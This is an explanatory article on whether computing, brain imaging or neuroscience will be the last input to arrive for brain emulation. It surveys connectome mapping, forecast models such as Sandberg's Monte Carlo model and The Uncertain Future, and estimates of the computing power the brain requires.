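# Will Computing, Brain Imaging or Developmental Biology Limit Brain-Inspired AI?

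## What it means to copy the brain, and what can limit it

Brain-inspired AI is artificial intelligence whose design comes from the brain. The resemblance can be loose, as when engineers borrow a single principle of how brain cells learn, or as close as a cell-by-cell computer model of one particular brain. It is appealing as a route to human-level AI because the human brain is a working example of what engineers want to build. Among forecasters who took this route seriously, some expected to wait for faster computers, some for microscopes able to map a whole brain, and some for biologists to work out how brain tissue works. They disagreed partly because the word "copy" covers several quite different projects.

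### Neurons, wiring maps and recordings

A neuron is a cell that collects signals from other cells. When enough of them arrive together, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, down a thin fibre. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses differ in strength and change with experience, and neuroscientists generally think these changes are the basis of learning and memory.

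A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system, or in part of one, and of the synapses between them. Researchers make it from dead tissue. They fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections some tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), image every section with an electron microscope, and use software to trace each neuron from one section to the next. People or further software then correct the tracing errors, which is called proofreading. Expansion microscopy is a newer alternative in which researchers swell the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can resolve its synapses. They can also label particular molecules during this process.

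Functional recording measures neurons' activity in a living animal, using either electrodes or fluorescent molecules that brighten when a neuron is active. A wiring map shows which neurons connect but leaves much of their behaviour undetermined. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), modellers use recordings to tune the unknown properties of their model neurons, then check the finished model against recorded activity that was not used for tuning. Recording requires a living brain and mapping destroys it, so a laboratory that wants both from one animal must record first and slice the brain afterwards, which few have done.

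The animals in this field differ enormously in how many neurons they have. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302. The map of one adult female fruit fly's brain contains 139,255, according to *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) gives about 70 million for the mouse, and the usual estimate for humans is 86 billion. The fly therefore has about 460 times as many neurons as the worm, the mouse about 500 times as many as the fly, and the human about 1,200 times as many as the mouse.

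The well-known figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is a rough estimate. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four male brains, from which one can infer only that the average is between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, using the same method, gives a range of 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. This hardly matters here, because an error of a third in the neuron count is small compared with the many powers of ten of uncertainty about how much detail a model of each neuron needs.

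Mapping a brain's synapses takes more work than mapping its neurons because synapses are far more numerous. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) reports about 100 million synapses in the fly brain. *Multiscale Mechanobiology in Brain Physiology and Diseases* gives roughly 150 trillion for the human brain, or about 7,000 for each neuron in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

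### Three ways of copying

The most literal way to copy a brain is to scan an adult one and run the result on a computer. In their roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) divide this project into three capabilities: imaging the brain in enough detail, turning the images into a software model, and running the model on a computer. The plan is attractive because it seems to need so little theory. They hypothesise that a team needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, but doesn't need to know why a given patch of cortex is organised as it is. If some rhythm across millions of cells matters for thought, a correct model of the cells will produce it even if no one understands it.

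Copying a brain still requires some understanding of it. Researchers must know enough to tell which data matter before they collect them, and enough about what the brain does as a whole to test whether a model works. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo published on a web forum, compares a brain scan to the learned weights of an artificial neural network. It argues that the scan is useless without a model of how neurons compute, and that even a perfect model of neurons is useless without the wiring of the brain one wants to copy.

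Another way is to copy the process that builds a brain. Every human brain grows from a fertilised egg, guided by a genome that holds far less information than a list of the brain's connections would. A team taking this route would model how cells divide, migrate, specialise and send out fibres, and would let the brain assemble itself in software. The team would not need to scan an adult brain, except perhaps to check the result. It would need the genome, which laboratories can already read, and a detailed knowledge of developmental biology, which is much harder to get because researchers can read a gene without knowing what it does to a growing tissue. It would also need the computing power to simulate the growth, and then a body and surroundings from which the new brain could learn, since a newborn brain has few of an adult's skills.

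The loosest way to copy the brain is to use its general principles and leave out the rest of the biology. Li, Heinel and colleagues (2025) name three candidate principles: synapses that change with use, communication by sparse spikes, and the association of information from several senses. This approach requires an idea from neuroscience and enough computing to train a system built on it, but no connectome. Unlike a scanned copy of a brain, the system doesn't have to behave like the original to succeed, so a principle that turns out to be poor biology may still make a good machine.

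So the three projects draw on different sciences. Imaging is indispensable to the first and nearly irrelevant to the other two, and a theory of development is central only to the project that aims to grow a brain. Anyone who claims that "brain scanning will be the bottleneck" therefore needs to say which project they mean.

Older AI forecasts can mislead readers today because they may use "neuromorphic" in a different sense. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009) introduced The Uncertain Future, a web tool that let users build their own AI forecasts. The tool's *Frequently Asked Questions* define "neuromorphic AI" as a software model of the human brain, detailed enough to reproduce general intelligence, whose programmers need not understand how it works, which describes the scanning project. Today "neuromorphic" usually describes hardware. Uptime Institute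 (2025), an advisory body for data centres, uses the word for chips that implement neurons in silicon and for machines such as SpiNNaker in Manchester, which has a million processor cores. Engineers can build such a machine without a map of any brain, and a brain model can run on ordinary processors.

### Emulation, simulation and the level of detail

A model can match a brain's behaviour without working the way the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those results at some stated level of detail.

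Sandberg and Bostrom define simulation and emulation formally. A brain has a state x(t) at time t. Its dynamics f and an input I determine its next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state, dynamics F and output function G simulates the brain if, from a matching starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny difference at the start grows until the model and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that the copy does something the original might well have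 done.

An example from Zanichelli and colleagues shows why it matters whether a model emulates a brain or only imitates a person. A language model trained on someone's diary may imitate their style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would find the memory or report that there was none. The two are hard to tell apart on topics the diary covers, so good performance on familiar tests is weak evidence that a model is an emulation. The looser term "brain simulation" also covers large models of brain activity that use realistic neurons but connect them by statistical rules instead of copying a particular brain.

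In practice, what counts as a fully accurate model of the brain is a matter of convention. Schons's demanding standard requires a verified wiring diagram of all neurons, varied cell types, connections that grow and disappear, chemical signalling systems that influence one another, timing to the millisecond and a virtual body. He says no existing model meets it.

"Level of detail" means the finest biological structure that a model represents. The 2008 roadmap ranks eleven levels. A very coarse model treats each brain region as a unit with a particular function. Finer models represent the average activity of groups of neurons, and then the spikes of each neuron. Still finer models include ion channels, the pores through which electric current crosses a cell's membrane, then the concentrations of chemicals and proteins inside the cell, then single molecules, and finally quantum effects. In an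 informal poll, most workshop participants thought that emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and the chemistry inside cells, and that the scan would have to resolve 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Two hoped that less detail would be enough, and two suspected that early emulations might need much more.

The hope of copying a brain without simulating every atom rests on what physicists call scale separation, which means that a system's behavior at one level can be predicted without tracking the details below it. A programmer can predict what a computer will do from its logic operations and ignore the currents in the circuits, because small disturbances in the currents do not change the logic. In a turbulent fluid, by contrast, small eddies alter large ones. If the brain has scale separation at some level, a model can stop at that level. Sandberg and Bostrom concede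 that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question of which biological details are necessary among the field's central unsolved problems.

### Moore's law and the input that arrives last

Computing has the best-known trend of all the inputs. Moore's law, in the strict sense that The Uncertain Future uses, is Gordon Moore's 1965 observation about the number of transistors that manufacturers can cheaply fit on a chip, which doubles about every two years. Many writers use the name loosely for the falling cost of computing. Sandberg (2014) does this in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, where he treats the law as a forecast of computing power per dollar. The two trends can differ, because a chip may gain transistors without getting cheaper to use, and a better design may do more calculations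 with the same number of transistors. A project to run a copy of a brain has to buy calculations, so the loose sense is the relevant one. The usual measure of speed is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetical operations on decimal numbers that a machine performs per second.

Computers improve because a mass market pays for them, as the 2008 roadmap points out, but other inputs, such as microscopy and the modelling of neurons, depend on research budgets. Some of the necessary work, such as handling very large numbers of tissue blocks, has almost no use outside brain emulation, and its progress is the hardest to forecast.

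A simple rule connects these trends to a date. Suppose that a project needs every one of its inputs. It can then succeed only when the last of them arrives, and Sandberg builds his forecast of brain emulation on exactly this condition:

T(emulation) = max{ T(computing), T(scanning), T(understanding) }

Emulation needs computing, scanning and understanding, so it is limited by whichever arrives last, and speeding up the others doesn't bring it forward. For example, if computing were ready in 2035, scanning in 2045 and understanding in 2060 (these dates are invented), emulation would arrive in 2060. Having computers ready five years sooner wouldn't change that date. If faster progress in neuroscience moved understanding to 2040, emulation would arrive in 2045, because scanning would then be the limiting input.

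The rule also means that reasonable odds for each input can still leave poor odds for all three. If each has an even chance of arriving by 2050, and the chances are independent, the chance that all three arrive by then is one in eight. It also matters which input comes last, because extra funding helps some more than others. Sandberg and Bostrom judge that money can buy more microscopes or a larger computer fairly directly, but that gaps in neuroscientific understanding respond less to spending.

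One complication is that progress in one input can speed up progress in another. Better microscopes and better image-processing software each make the other more useful. Faster computers have also made it practical to train the AI systems that now trace neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that these systems have cut the cost of proofreading to about that of taking the images. The maximum rule still holds, but an advance in computing can now change the date of emulation by speeding up a slower input. Sandberg says that his own model leaves out the feedback between scanning and neuroscience, and that perhaps it should be included. Slow progress in one field may also reduce demand and funding for work in neighbouring fields.

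The other complication is that the level of detail affects the requirements for hardware, scanning and understanding all at once. A model that divides each neuron into compartments needs roughly a hundred times as much computing as one that treats it as a point, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. If it also has more parameters per neuron, the scan must supply more data to set them. The Uncertain Future treats the hardware requirement as independent of the other two, and lists this among its model's simplifications. All three would fall if only coarse structure turned out to matter, and rise if every neuron did.

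A more detailed model of the brain does seem to need more computing and scanning, but according to the 2008 roadmap it needs less understanding. Basic mechanics is well understood, so a model built from molecules needs little theory of what any brain region is for, though it needs an enormous amount of computing and data. A model built from whole regions would run on modest hardware, but its makers would need to know what each region computes, and no one has worked that out. Up to a point, then, a team can make up for gaps in its understanding by modelling the brain in finer detail, with more computing and scanning.

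## Forecast models that calculated which technology would arrive last

### Kurzweil's exponential curves and Allen's objection

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, made the best-known forecast that engineers will copy the brain. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he argued that computing and brain scanning both improve exponentially. He expected finer scans to show researchers how each region of the brain works, and faster computers to let them turn that knowledge into working models. He predicted that by 2029 they would run simulations accurate enough to have human-level intelligence.

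He based the forecast on what he called the law of accelerating returns, the idea that each generation of technology helps people build the next, so progress speeds up. *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), a blog post from The Dish on the dispute that his forecast provoked, quotes his estimate that the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate when he was writing.

By Kurzweil's own figures, computers were close to fast enough. He estimated that matching the brain's functions would take 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second, scaling up from work on the auditory cortex and the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The ten fastest supercomputers of 2008 already ran at about that speed. So his date of 2029 rested mostly on scanning and on what researchers would learn from the scans. His argument is weakest on this last point, because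 computing speed and scan resolution can be measured and plotted against time, but understanding has no unit. He had trends for the first two and inferred from them that understanding would advance as well. He also attached no probabilities to his dates, as Rayhawk and colleagues pointed out.

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked that inference in *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their case. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the software has to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, some way of duplicating brains, or a design that engineers make from scratch. Allen thought a detailed understanding unlikely by 2045, because neuroscientists had barely begun and would have to speed up enormously to finish in time. He and Greaves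 expected progress to slow instead, because of what they called the "complexity brake". The closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find among neurons, and the harder the brain becomes to understand.

There are two claims here. The first is that research keeps revealing more to explain. That may well be true, but studying the brain increases only our estimate of the remaining work, not the brain's complexity. This is a reason to distrust early dates, but not to think the work is endless. The second claim is that each new finding takes more effort than the last, which does affect the date. If research effort and the effort needed for one finding both doubled every ten years, the number of findings per year would stay the same, so exponential growth in the tools would produce only steady progress in understanding.

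Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, published on 19 October, complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book, because Allen cited only a 2001 essay and did not answer the book's arguments. That may be fair, but it does not settle whether new findings take more and more effort. On the substance, Kurzweil argued that the brain's design cannot be as intricate as Allen supposed, because the genome that specifies it is small.

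Allen's objection is strongest against attempts to work out the brain's principles and build a machine on them. But the variation among neurons matters even to a team that only scans a brain and simulates it, because the team needs an accurate model of every kind of cell that behaves differently.

### What the 2008 roadmap expected

Sandberg and Bostrom did not single out one technology as the last to arrive. They saw no obvious bottleneck because they thought most of the capabilities on their list could advance in parallel, with few having to wait for another to be complete. In 2008, for example, methods for preserving and handling tissue could not have coped with a whole human brain, but they worked well enough on small samples for engineers to develop better microscopes. Sandberg and Bostrom judged that if anything was scarce at the time, it was the ability to process and interpret images,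 more than the images themselves.

The forecast models divided the work into two phases. In the first, researchers find out what level of detail a brain model needs and build an automated pipeline that turns tissue into a working simulation. In the second, they scale that pipeline up from small brains to large ones. The limiting factor could therefore change between phases. A gap in understanding can stop the first phase even when computers and microscopes are plentiful, whereas the second depends much more on how many machines a project can afford.

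The roadmap discusses the consequences of each order of arrival in more detail. If computing comes last, a laboratory will emulate an insect, then a mouse, then larger mammals as computers become more powerful, so society will see human emulation coming and have time to prepare. If scanning resolution, image interpretation or neuron modelling comes last, computers will already be powerful enough, and a small project could go quickly from simple animals to humans. More funding could end a shortage of scanning capacity, so in that case the date would depend largely on funders.

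### The Uncertain Future

None of this gives a probability for any year. The Uncertain Future, a web tool that Rayhawk and his co-authors presented in 2009, was an attempt to supply one. According to Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future*, a short description that accompanies the program's code, seven people did most of the work in the summer of 2008 at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Users entered their beliefs, and the program calculated what those beliefs implied. The developers made no forecast of their own.

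For a copied brain there were five questions. Users gave the chance that human-level AI is possible at all, the year in which Moore's law would end, the computing power that a brain model needs, the money available to the best-funded project, and the date by which scientists would know enough about the brain. The program then calculated, for each year up to 2070:

P(copied brain by year t) = P(possible) × P(enough hardware by t) × P(enough knowledge by t)

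For example, if the answers for some year were 90%, 50% and 40%, multiplying them would give an 18% chance that the last of the technologies had arrived by then.

Most answers took the form of a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve drawn over the logarithm of a quantity. It suits cases where people are unsure how many zeros a number has. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* also justifies it on the grounds that multiplying many independent uncertainties tends to produce this shape, just as adding them tends to produce an ordinary bell curve.

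The program counted dates in years from 1950, roughly when serious work on AI began. Users could load ready-made curves that the tool's makers had derived from published opinions. The curve for Kurzweil's view on brain knowledge had a mean of 1.8976 in base-10 logarithms. Since 10 to that power is 79, the curve centres on 2029. Its standard deviation of 0.04 corresponds to multiplying or dividing the 79 years by about 1.1, which gives roughly a two-in-three chance of a date between 2022 and 2037. The neurobiologist Steven Rose doubted that software could capture the brain because he suspected that the brain also computes through genetic and hormonal processes. The makers turned his doubts into a curve centred on 2266. A third curve, for the neuroscientist Henry Markram, centred on 2018, but nobody had built a working copy of a human brain by the end of that year.

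The hardware part needs one more step, which *A5 Math*, the tool's technical notes, explains. A project has enough hardware when

(computing power per dollar) × (dollars available) > (computing power needed)

Dividing both sides by the number of dollars gives a threshold for how much computing power each dollar must buy. Dividing one log-normal quantity by another subtracts their logarithms, so the threshold is also log-normal. The mean of its logarithm is the difference between the means of the two logarithms, and the variance is the sum of their variances.

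One of the ready-made answers, drawn from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was a computing requirement of about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, with a standard deviation of three powers of ten. If a user was also unsure of the budget by one power of ten, the combined standard deviation was the square root of 9 + 1, or about 3.2, hardly more than the 3 from the requirement alone. Anyone who wanted a sharper forecast of the hardware date therefore had to find out how much detail a brain model needs, and could mostly ignore the budget. On the other side of the inequality, computing power per dollar first rose exponentially and then flattened towards a ceiling, whose height depended on the year in which the user expected Moore's law to end.

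The Uncertain Future had no separate questions about neuroimaging or developmental biology. Users had to include neuroimaging in their answer about knowledge of the brain, together with the theory of how neurons compute. The tool's definition of a copied brain hardly allows for one grown from its genome. The tool could therefore show whether a user's beliefs made hardware or knowledge more likely to arrive last, but not whether the missing knowledge was a scan, a theory of neurons or an account of how brains grow.

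The tool treats the need for hardware as independent of the need for scanning and understanding, a flaw its makers admitted. A hypothetical case shows the resulting error. Suppose there is an even chance that a coarse model is enough. If it is, hardware and knowledge each have an 80% chance of being ready by 2040. If it is not, each has a 20% chance. Overall, each has a 50% chance, and the tool would multiply these to get a 25% chance that both are ready. The correct figure is 34% (half of 64% plus half of 4%). The chance that neither is ready is also 34%, but the tool would again give 25%. Assuming independence therefore understates the chances of both early success and long delay. The makers acknowledged that this happens with any cause that speeds or slows all the technologies together.

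Even so, the tool was better than arguing about a single date. Two people who disagreed by fifty years could compare their answers and might find that they agreed about computing and differed only over neuroscience. Rayhawk and colleagues also report that many users discovered that the story they thought most likely had less than half of their total probability.

### Prerequisites that a forecast leaves out

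A model can only find a bottleneck among the inputs it includes. In *Will We Hit a Wall?*, Alstott (2014) made this his main objection to existing forecasts. He argued that brain emulation depends on a network of technologies, and that most forecasters consider only a fraction of them. A slow technology among those they neglect can hold back all the others, even though nobody has forecast when it will arrive. He also argued that forecasters can find such a technology even with rather inaccurate predictions, and that finding it early lets researchers direct their effort to it.

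The arithmetic supports his argument. If a project has three independent prerequisites and each has a 90% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all are ready is 73%. With twenty such prerequisites, it is 12%. Twenty is a realistic number, since the 2008 roadmap divides scanning, translation and simulation into that many narrower capabilities, including preserving the tissue, identifying cell types and moving data between processors. These are not fully independent, so 12% is too low. Better image processing, for example, would help with several at once. But a forecaster who estimates dates for only three broad inputs can easily base each date on the most familiar capability in the group, when it should be based on the slowest.

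*The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), another forecast from the same year, has a different list of technologies: scanning, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and surroundings for it. It treats the development of tiny probes that collect data from neurons as one of the factors whose future is most uncertain. Probes hardly figure in a forecast based on slicing and scanning dead tissue, but they might still be the last technology to arrive.

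### Sandberg's model, step by step

Sandberg's 2014 model is the fullest attempt to calculate which input would arrive last. It uses the Monte Carlo method, in which a program picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to see how often each result occurs. Sandberg ran 100,000 scenarios.

1. The program draws a level of detail. The draws centre on detailed electrophysiology, the level of ion channels and electric currents, with a spread of about one level either way. The level fixes how many objects the model has to represent, and hence the computing power it needs.
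2. It draws a budget for computing between $1 million and $1 billion. Each power of ten is equally likely, so a budget of $1 million to $10 million has the same chance as one of $100 million to $1 billion.
3. It draws a future for computing. Sandberg took historical data on computing power per dollar, picked points from them at random, with repeats allowed, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the picked points. Such a curve climbs steeply and then levels off, as physical limits will sooner or later require. Hardware is ready in the year when the budget buys enough computing.
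4. It draws a year within the next three decades when serious, industrial-scale research on scanning begins, and adds a delay for scanning. The delay averages ten years with a standard deviation of ten, and the program turns negative draws positive. Sandberg chose a decade by analogy with the project to read the human genome.
5. It adds a separate delay for neuroscience to the same starting year. This covers the work of turning a scan into a model that runs, and its standard deviation is thirty years, since nobody knows what kind of problem it will prove to be.
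6. It takes the latest of the dates for hardware, scanning and neuroscience.

Three invented draws show how this works. To keep the arithmetic simple, all three use the same computing curve. A dollar buys 10³ MIPS (millions of instructions per second) in 2015. That amount grows tenfold every five years until 2045, then tenfold every ten years until progress stops at 10¹⁵ MIPS in 2105.

In the first draw, a fairly coarse model needs 10¹³ MIPS and the budget is $100 million. Computing is ready in 2025, when each dollar buys 10¹³ ÷ 10⁸ = 10⁵ MIPS. Research begins in 2022. Scanning takes 12 years and is ready in 2034. Neuroscience takes 41 years and is ready last, so the emulation arrives in 2063. By then, a million dollars would pay for about 6,300 copies.

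The second draw has a much finer model, which needs 10²⁰ MIPS, and a budget of only $10 million. Each dollar must therefore buy 10¹³ MIPS, a level the curve reaches in 2085. Research begins in 2030, and scanning takes eight years, until 2038, while neuroscience takes 25, until 2055. Hardware arrives last, 30 years after neuroscience. A project that ran its emulation at a tenth of normal speed could start in 2075, but Sandberg left out this option. Had the model needed 10²³ MIPS, the required MIPS per dollar would have exceeded the curve's ceiling, and the emulation would never have arrived.

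The last draw has 10¹⁴ MIPS and a budget of $1 billion, so hardware is again ready in 2025. Research doesn't start until 2040. Scanning goes badly and takes 17 years, until 2057, while neuroscience goes well and takes nine, until 2049. Scanning is therefore the limiting input. Because both delays run from the same start, scanning can be limiting only if it takes longer than neuroscience, however early hardware is ready.

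### Why the answer moved

Sandberg's main run used computing data that Koh and Magee published in 2006. He repeated it with an older dataset, which the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001, and then with a pure exponential in place of the S-shaped curve. The median is the date by which half of the successful scenarios have arrived.

| Computing trend | Median date | Middle half of dates | Hardware never sufficient | Hardware last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last |
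|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee, S-curve | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | 56% | 8% | 35% |
| Nordhaus, S-curve | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Pure exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | none, given enough time | usually | rarely | rarely |

Changing the dataset moves the most frequent limit from computing in the first row to neuroscience in the second, although nothing about neuroscience has changed. This happens because the last three columns count only the scenarios in which emulation arrives. Nordhaus's data give much lower ceilings for computing, with a median for 2100 of 6.4 × 10⁸ million operations per second per dollar, against 7.7 × 10²⁰ in the main run. In many scenarios where sufficient hardware would have arrived late, it now never arrives, so those scenarios drop out of the count. The remaining scenarios tend to be the ones in which emulating a brain takes little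 computing power, and there neuroscience is more often last. This also explains why the more pessimistic data give an earlier median.

Counting scenarios that never get enough hardware as limited by hardware undoes the effect. Hardware is then the limit in 65% of all scenarios in the main run (20% plus 56% of the remaining 80%) and 67% with Nordhaus's data (51% plus 32% of the remaining 49%). Neuroscience falls to 28% and 25%, and scanning to 6% and 8%. The two datasets now give nearly the same shares, so the apparent difference in the limiting input came from a difference in how often emulation is possible at all.

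The pure exponential puts no ceiling on computing, but it delays the median date for emulation by half a century. The S-shaped curves can follow the faster growth in the data after 2000 and climb steeply before they level off. A single exponential has to fit the whole record, so it follows the slower long-run trend. It eventually meets any computing requirement, but usually after scanning and neuroscience are ready. Sandberg notes that fitting only the recent data could give a faster exponential, and that a forecaster who may choose where the data begin can get nearly any rate of progress. Even in the main run, the 90% range for computing per dollar in 2100 spans 37 powers of ten.

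The 65% should not carry much weight. Sandberg calls the model in many ways a combination of his own guesses, and the small share for scanning comes almost directly from one of them. He gave scanning an average of ten years and no budget constraint, so it could seldom finish last. He also let the level of detail affect only the hardware requirement. In a scenario with a very fine model, hardware therefore arrives late while scanning and neuroscience take no longer than usual, which exaggerates hardware's share. The Uncertain Future had admitted the same mistake five years earlier.

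Sandberg's arrival dates also ignore energy use, which is a good example of Alstott's point. He calculated how much power the emulations would draw and found that most would use far more than a living brain, and some more than the world's electricity production. Including energy use in the forecast would delay some emulations, because nobody could afford to run the computers even once they were powerful enough.

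### What has changed since 2014

The billion-dollar ceiling on the budget now looks too low, since AI companies build computing systems that cost many times as much. A brain emulation project could not count on that money, which is for other kinds of AI, but buyers can spend that much when they expect a large return. In the second invented draw, raising the budget from $10 million to $100 billion would bring the hardware date forward from 2085 to 2045, so neuroscience, at 2055, would arrive last.

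The assumption that computing and scan interpretation advance separately has also become less accurate. Some of what Sandberg classed as neuroscience was computer vision, so the cheaper proofreading that Zanichelli and colleagues describe shortens his neuroscience delay. Advances in computing have helped less with the rest of that delay, which consists of experiments on living neurons and checks on finished models.

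The start of industrial-scale research, on the other hand, seems to be slipping. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that a few hundred people worldwide work on brain emulation, in separate academic laboratories, and describes industrialising the whole process as a goal still to be achieved. Sandberg allowed thirty years for the start, from 2014 to 2044. If every year was equally likely, the average starting date was 2029. Excluding the years up to 2026 moves the average to 2035, which delays scanning and neuroscience by six years but leaves the hardware date unchanged. Together with the larger budgets, this makes computing less likely to arrive last than in Sandberg's original run.

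## Supercomputer simulations and the limit set by computing

In Sandberg's 2014 model, hardware was the limiting input in about two-thirds of scenarios. That share depends on how much computing a brain model needs. Published estimates range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second, mostly because they differ on what to count.

### Three estimates of the brain's computing needs

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. He estimated that such a program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point of an image, and that the retina checks about a million points ten times a second, which gives 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 10¹⁴ calculations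 per second for the whole brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives estimates of this kind limited weight. Nobody is sure that the programs do everything the retina does, and the rest of the brain may work quite differently. Some recent models of retinal cells, built from deep neural networks, also imply higher figures.

Sandberg and Bostrom counted parts instead. For each level of detail, they multiplied the number of parts in a brain by the operations per update and the updates per second. They estimated that a model of the average activity in groups of neurons needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one with ion channels and electric currents needs 10²², and one that follows every molecule needs 10⁴³. The arithmetic is rough. Carlsmith noticed that their inputs for spiking neurons (10¹⁵ connections, ten operations per update, 1,000 updates per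 second) multiply to 10¹⁹, although their table has 10¹⁸. The table also doesn't establish which level of detail a copy needs.

Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's tasks. He assumed 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Each spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a program can represent this with a single addition. Allowing up to about 100 operations per spike for complications gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron fires adds a similar amount. The simplest rule, applied 100 times a second, needs 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a standard description of how ion channels produce a spike, need about 10¹⁷ if solved 10,000 times a second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough,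 and put the chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

Several older estimates are higher because they assume that neurons fire about 100 times a second, which would take more energy than the brain has available. Carlsmith cites a calculation that an average of only 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

Brain emulation may need far more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s even if he is right, because a machine could match the brain's abilities without reproducing their internal causes. He also warns that he is not a neuroscientist, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

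### One brain, two ways of updating it

Even when modellers agree on the biology, a programming choice can greatly change the total number of operations a simulation needs. A brain with 86 billion neurons and 7,000 synapses per neuron would have 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses. This is probably too many, since 7,000 is a figure for the cortex and most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum. If updating a synapse takes ten operations, as in the 2008 roadmap, updating every synapse once would take 6 × 10¹⁵ operations.

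An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If each neuron fires once a second, the synapses need

6 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 1 update per second × 10 operations = 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

A clock-driven program updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not anything has happened there. It needs

6 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 10,000 updates per second × 10 operations = 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

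The second program does 10,000 times as much work to simulate the same brain, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. If a synapse's signal simply fades at a known rate between spikes, the event-driven program can calculate in one step how far the signal has faded since the last spike.

The saving is usually smaller. At ten spikes per second, it drops to a factor of 1,000. The neurons must also be simulated, and the Hodgkin–Huxley equations are hard to make event-driven because the voltages they describe change continuously. By Carlsmith's figures, these equations take 120 operations per neuron for every 0.1 milliseconds, so 86 billion neurons need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s even when few of their synapses are active. The total then falls from 6 × 10¹⁹ to about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a factor of roughly 600.

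Most simulation software for graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run most AI) is still clock-driven, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Neuromorphic chips are generally event-driven. Hala Point, an Intel machine at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, can represent up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, or only about 110 synapses per neuron. It could represent far fewer neurons if each had as many connections as a cortical cell.

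### Where Moore's law stands

Aimone (2017), in *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms*, expected transistors to shrink for only two or three more generations beyond the 10-nanometre chips of the time. Manufacturers have slightly exceeded that, with generations labelled 7, 5 and 3 nanometres, and the Taiwanese company TSMC began volume production of a 2-nanometre generation at the end of 2025. But the labels no longer correspond to any measured length on the chip, and TSMC took about three years to move from 3 to 2 nanometres, longer than the two years of Moore's law in its strict sense.

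An older problem, the end of Dennard scaling, matters more for brain models. Smaller transistors used to need proportionately less power, and engineers used the saving to run chips faster. Aimone points out that this scaling had already ended, and that ordinary processors had stayed near 4 gigahertz for about ten years because faster ones would overheat. Since then, machines have gained speed mainly by doing more calculations in parallel. This suits brain models, whose neurons all work at once, but it means more data must move between processors.

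Computing per dollar is still improving. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, could do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020 and cost about $1 billion, according to Carlsmith. Zanichelli and colleagues give 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for El Capitan, a 2024 American supercomputer, and $600 million as a typical price for a leading supercomputer. That is about seven times as much computing per dollar in four years. This slightly overstates the improvement, because Fugaku's price included the cost of developing its technology.

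These figures also test the roadmap's forecasts. Sandberg and Bostrom made a cautious projection from the prices of ordinary computers and an optimistic one from the prices of supercomputers. According to the cautious projection, $1 billion would buy 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2023. The optimistic one gave 2008. El Capitan shows that the cautious projection was about right. The same projection gives 2049 as the year when $1 billion would buy a machine able to run a simulation at the ion-channel level in real time.

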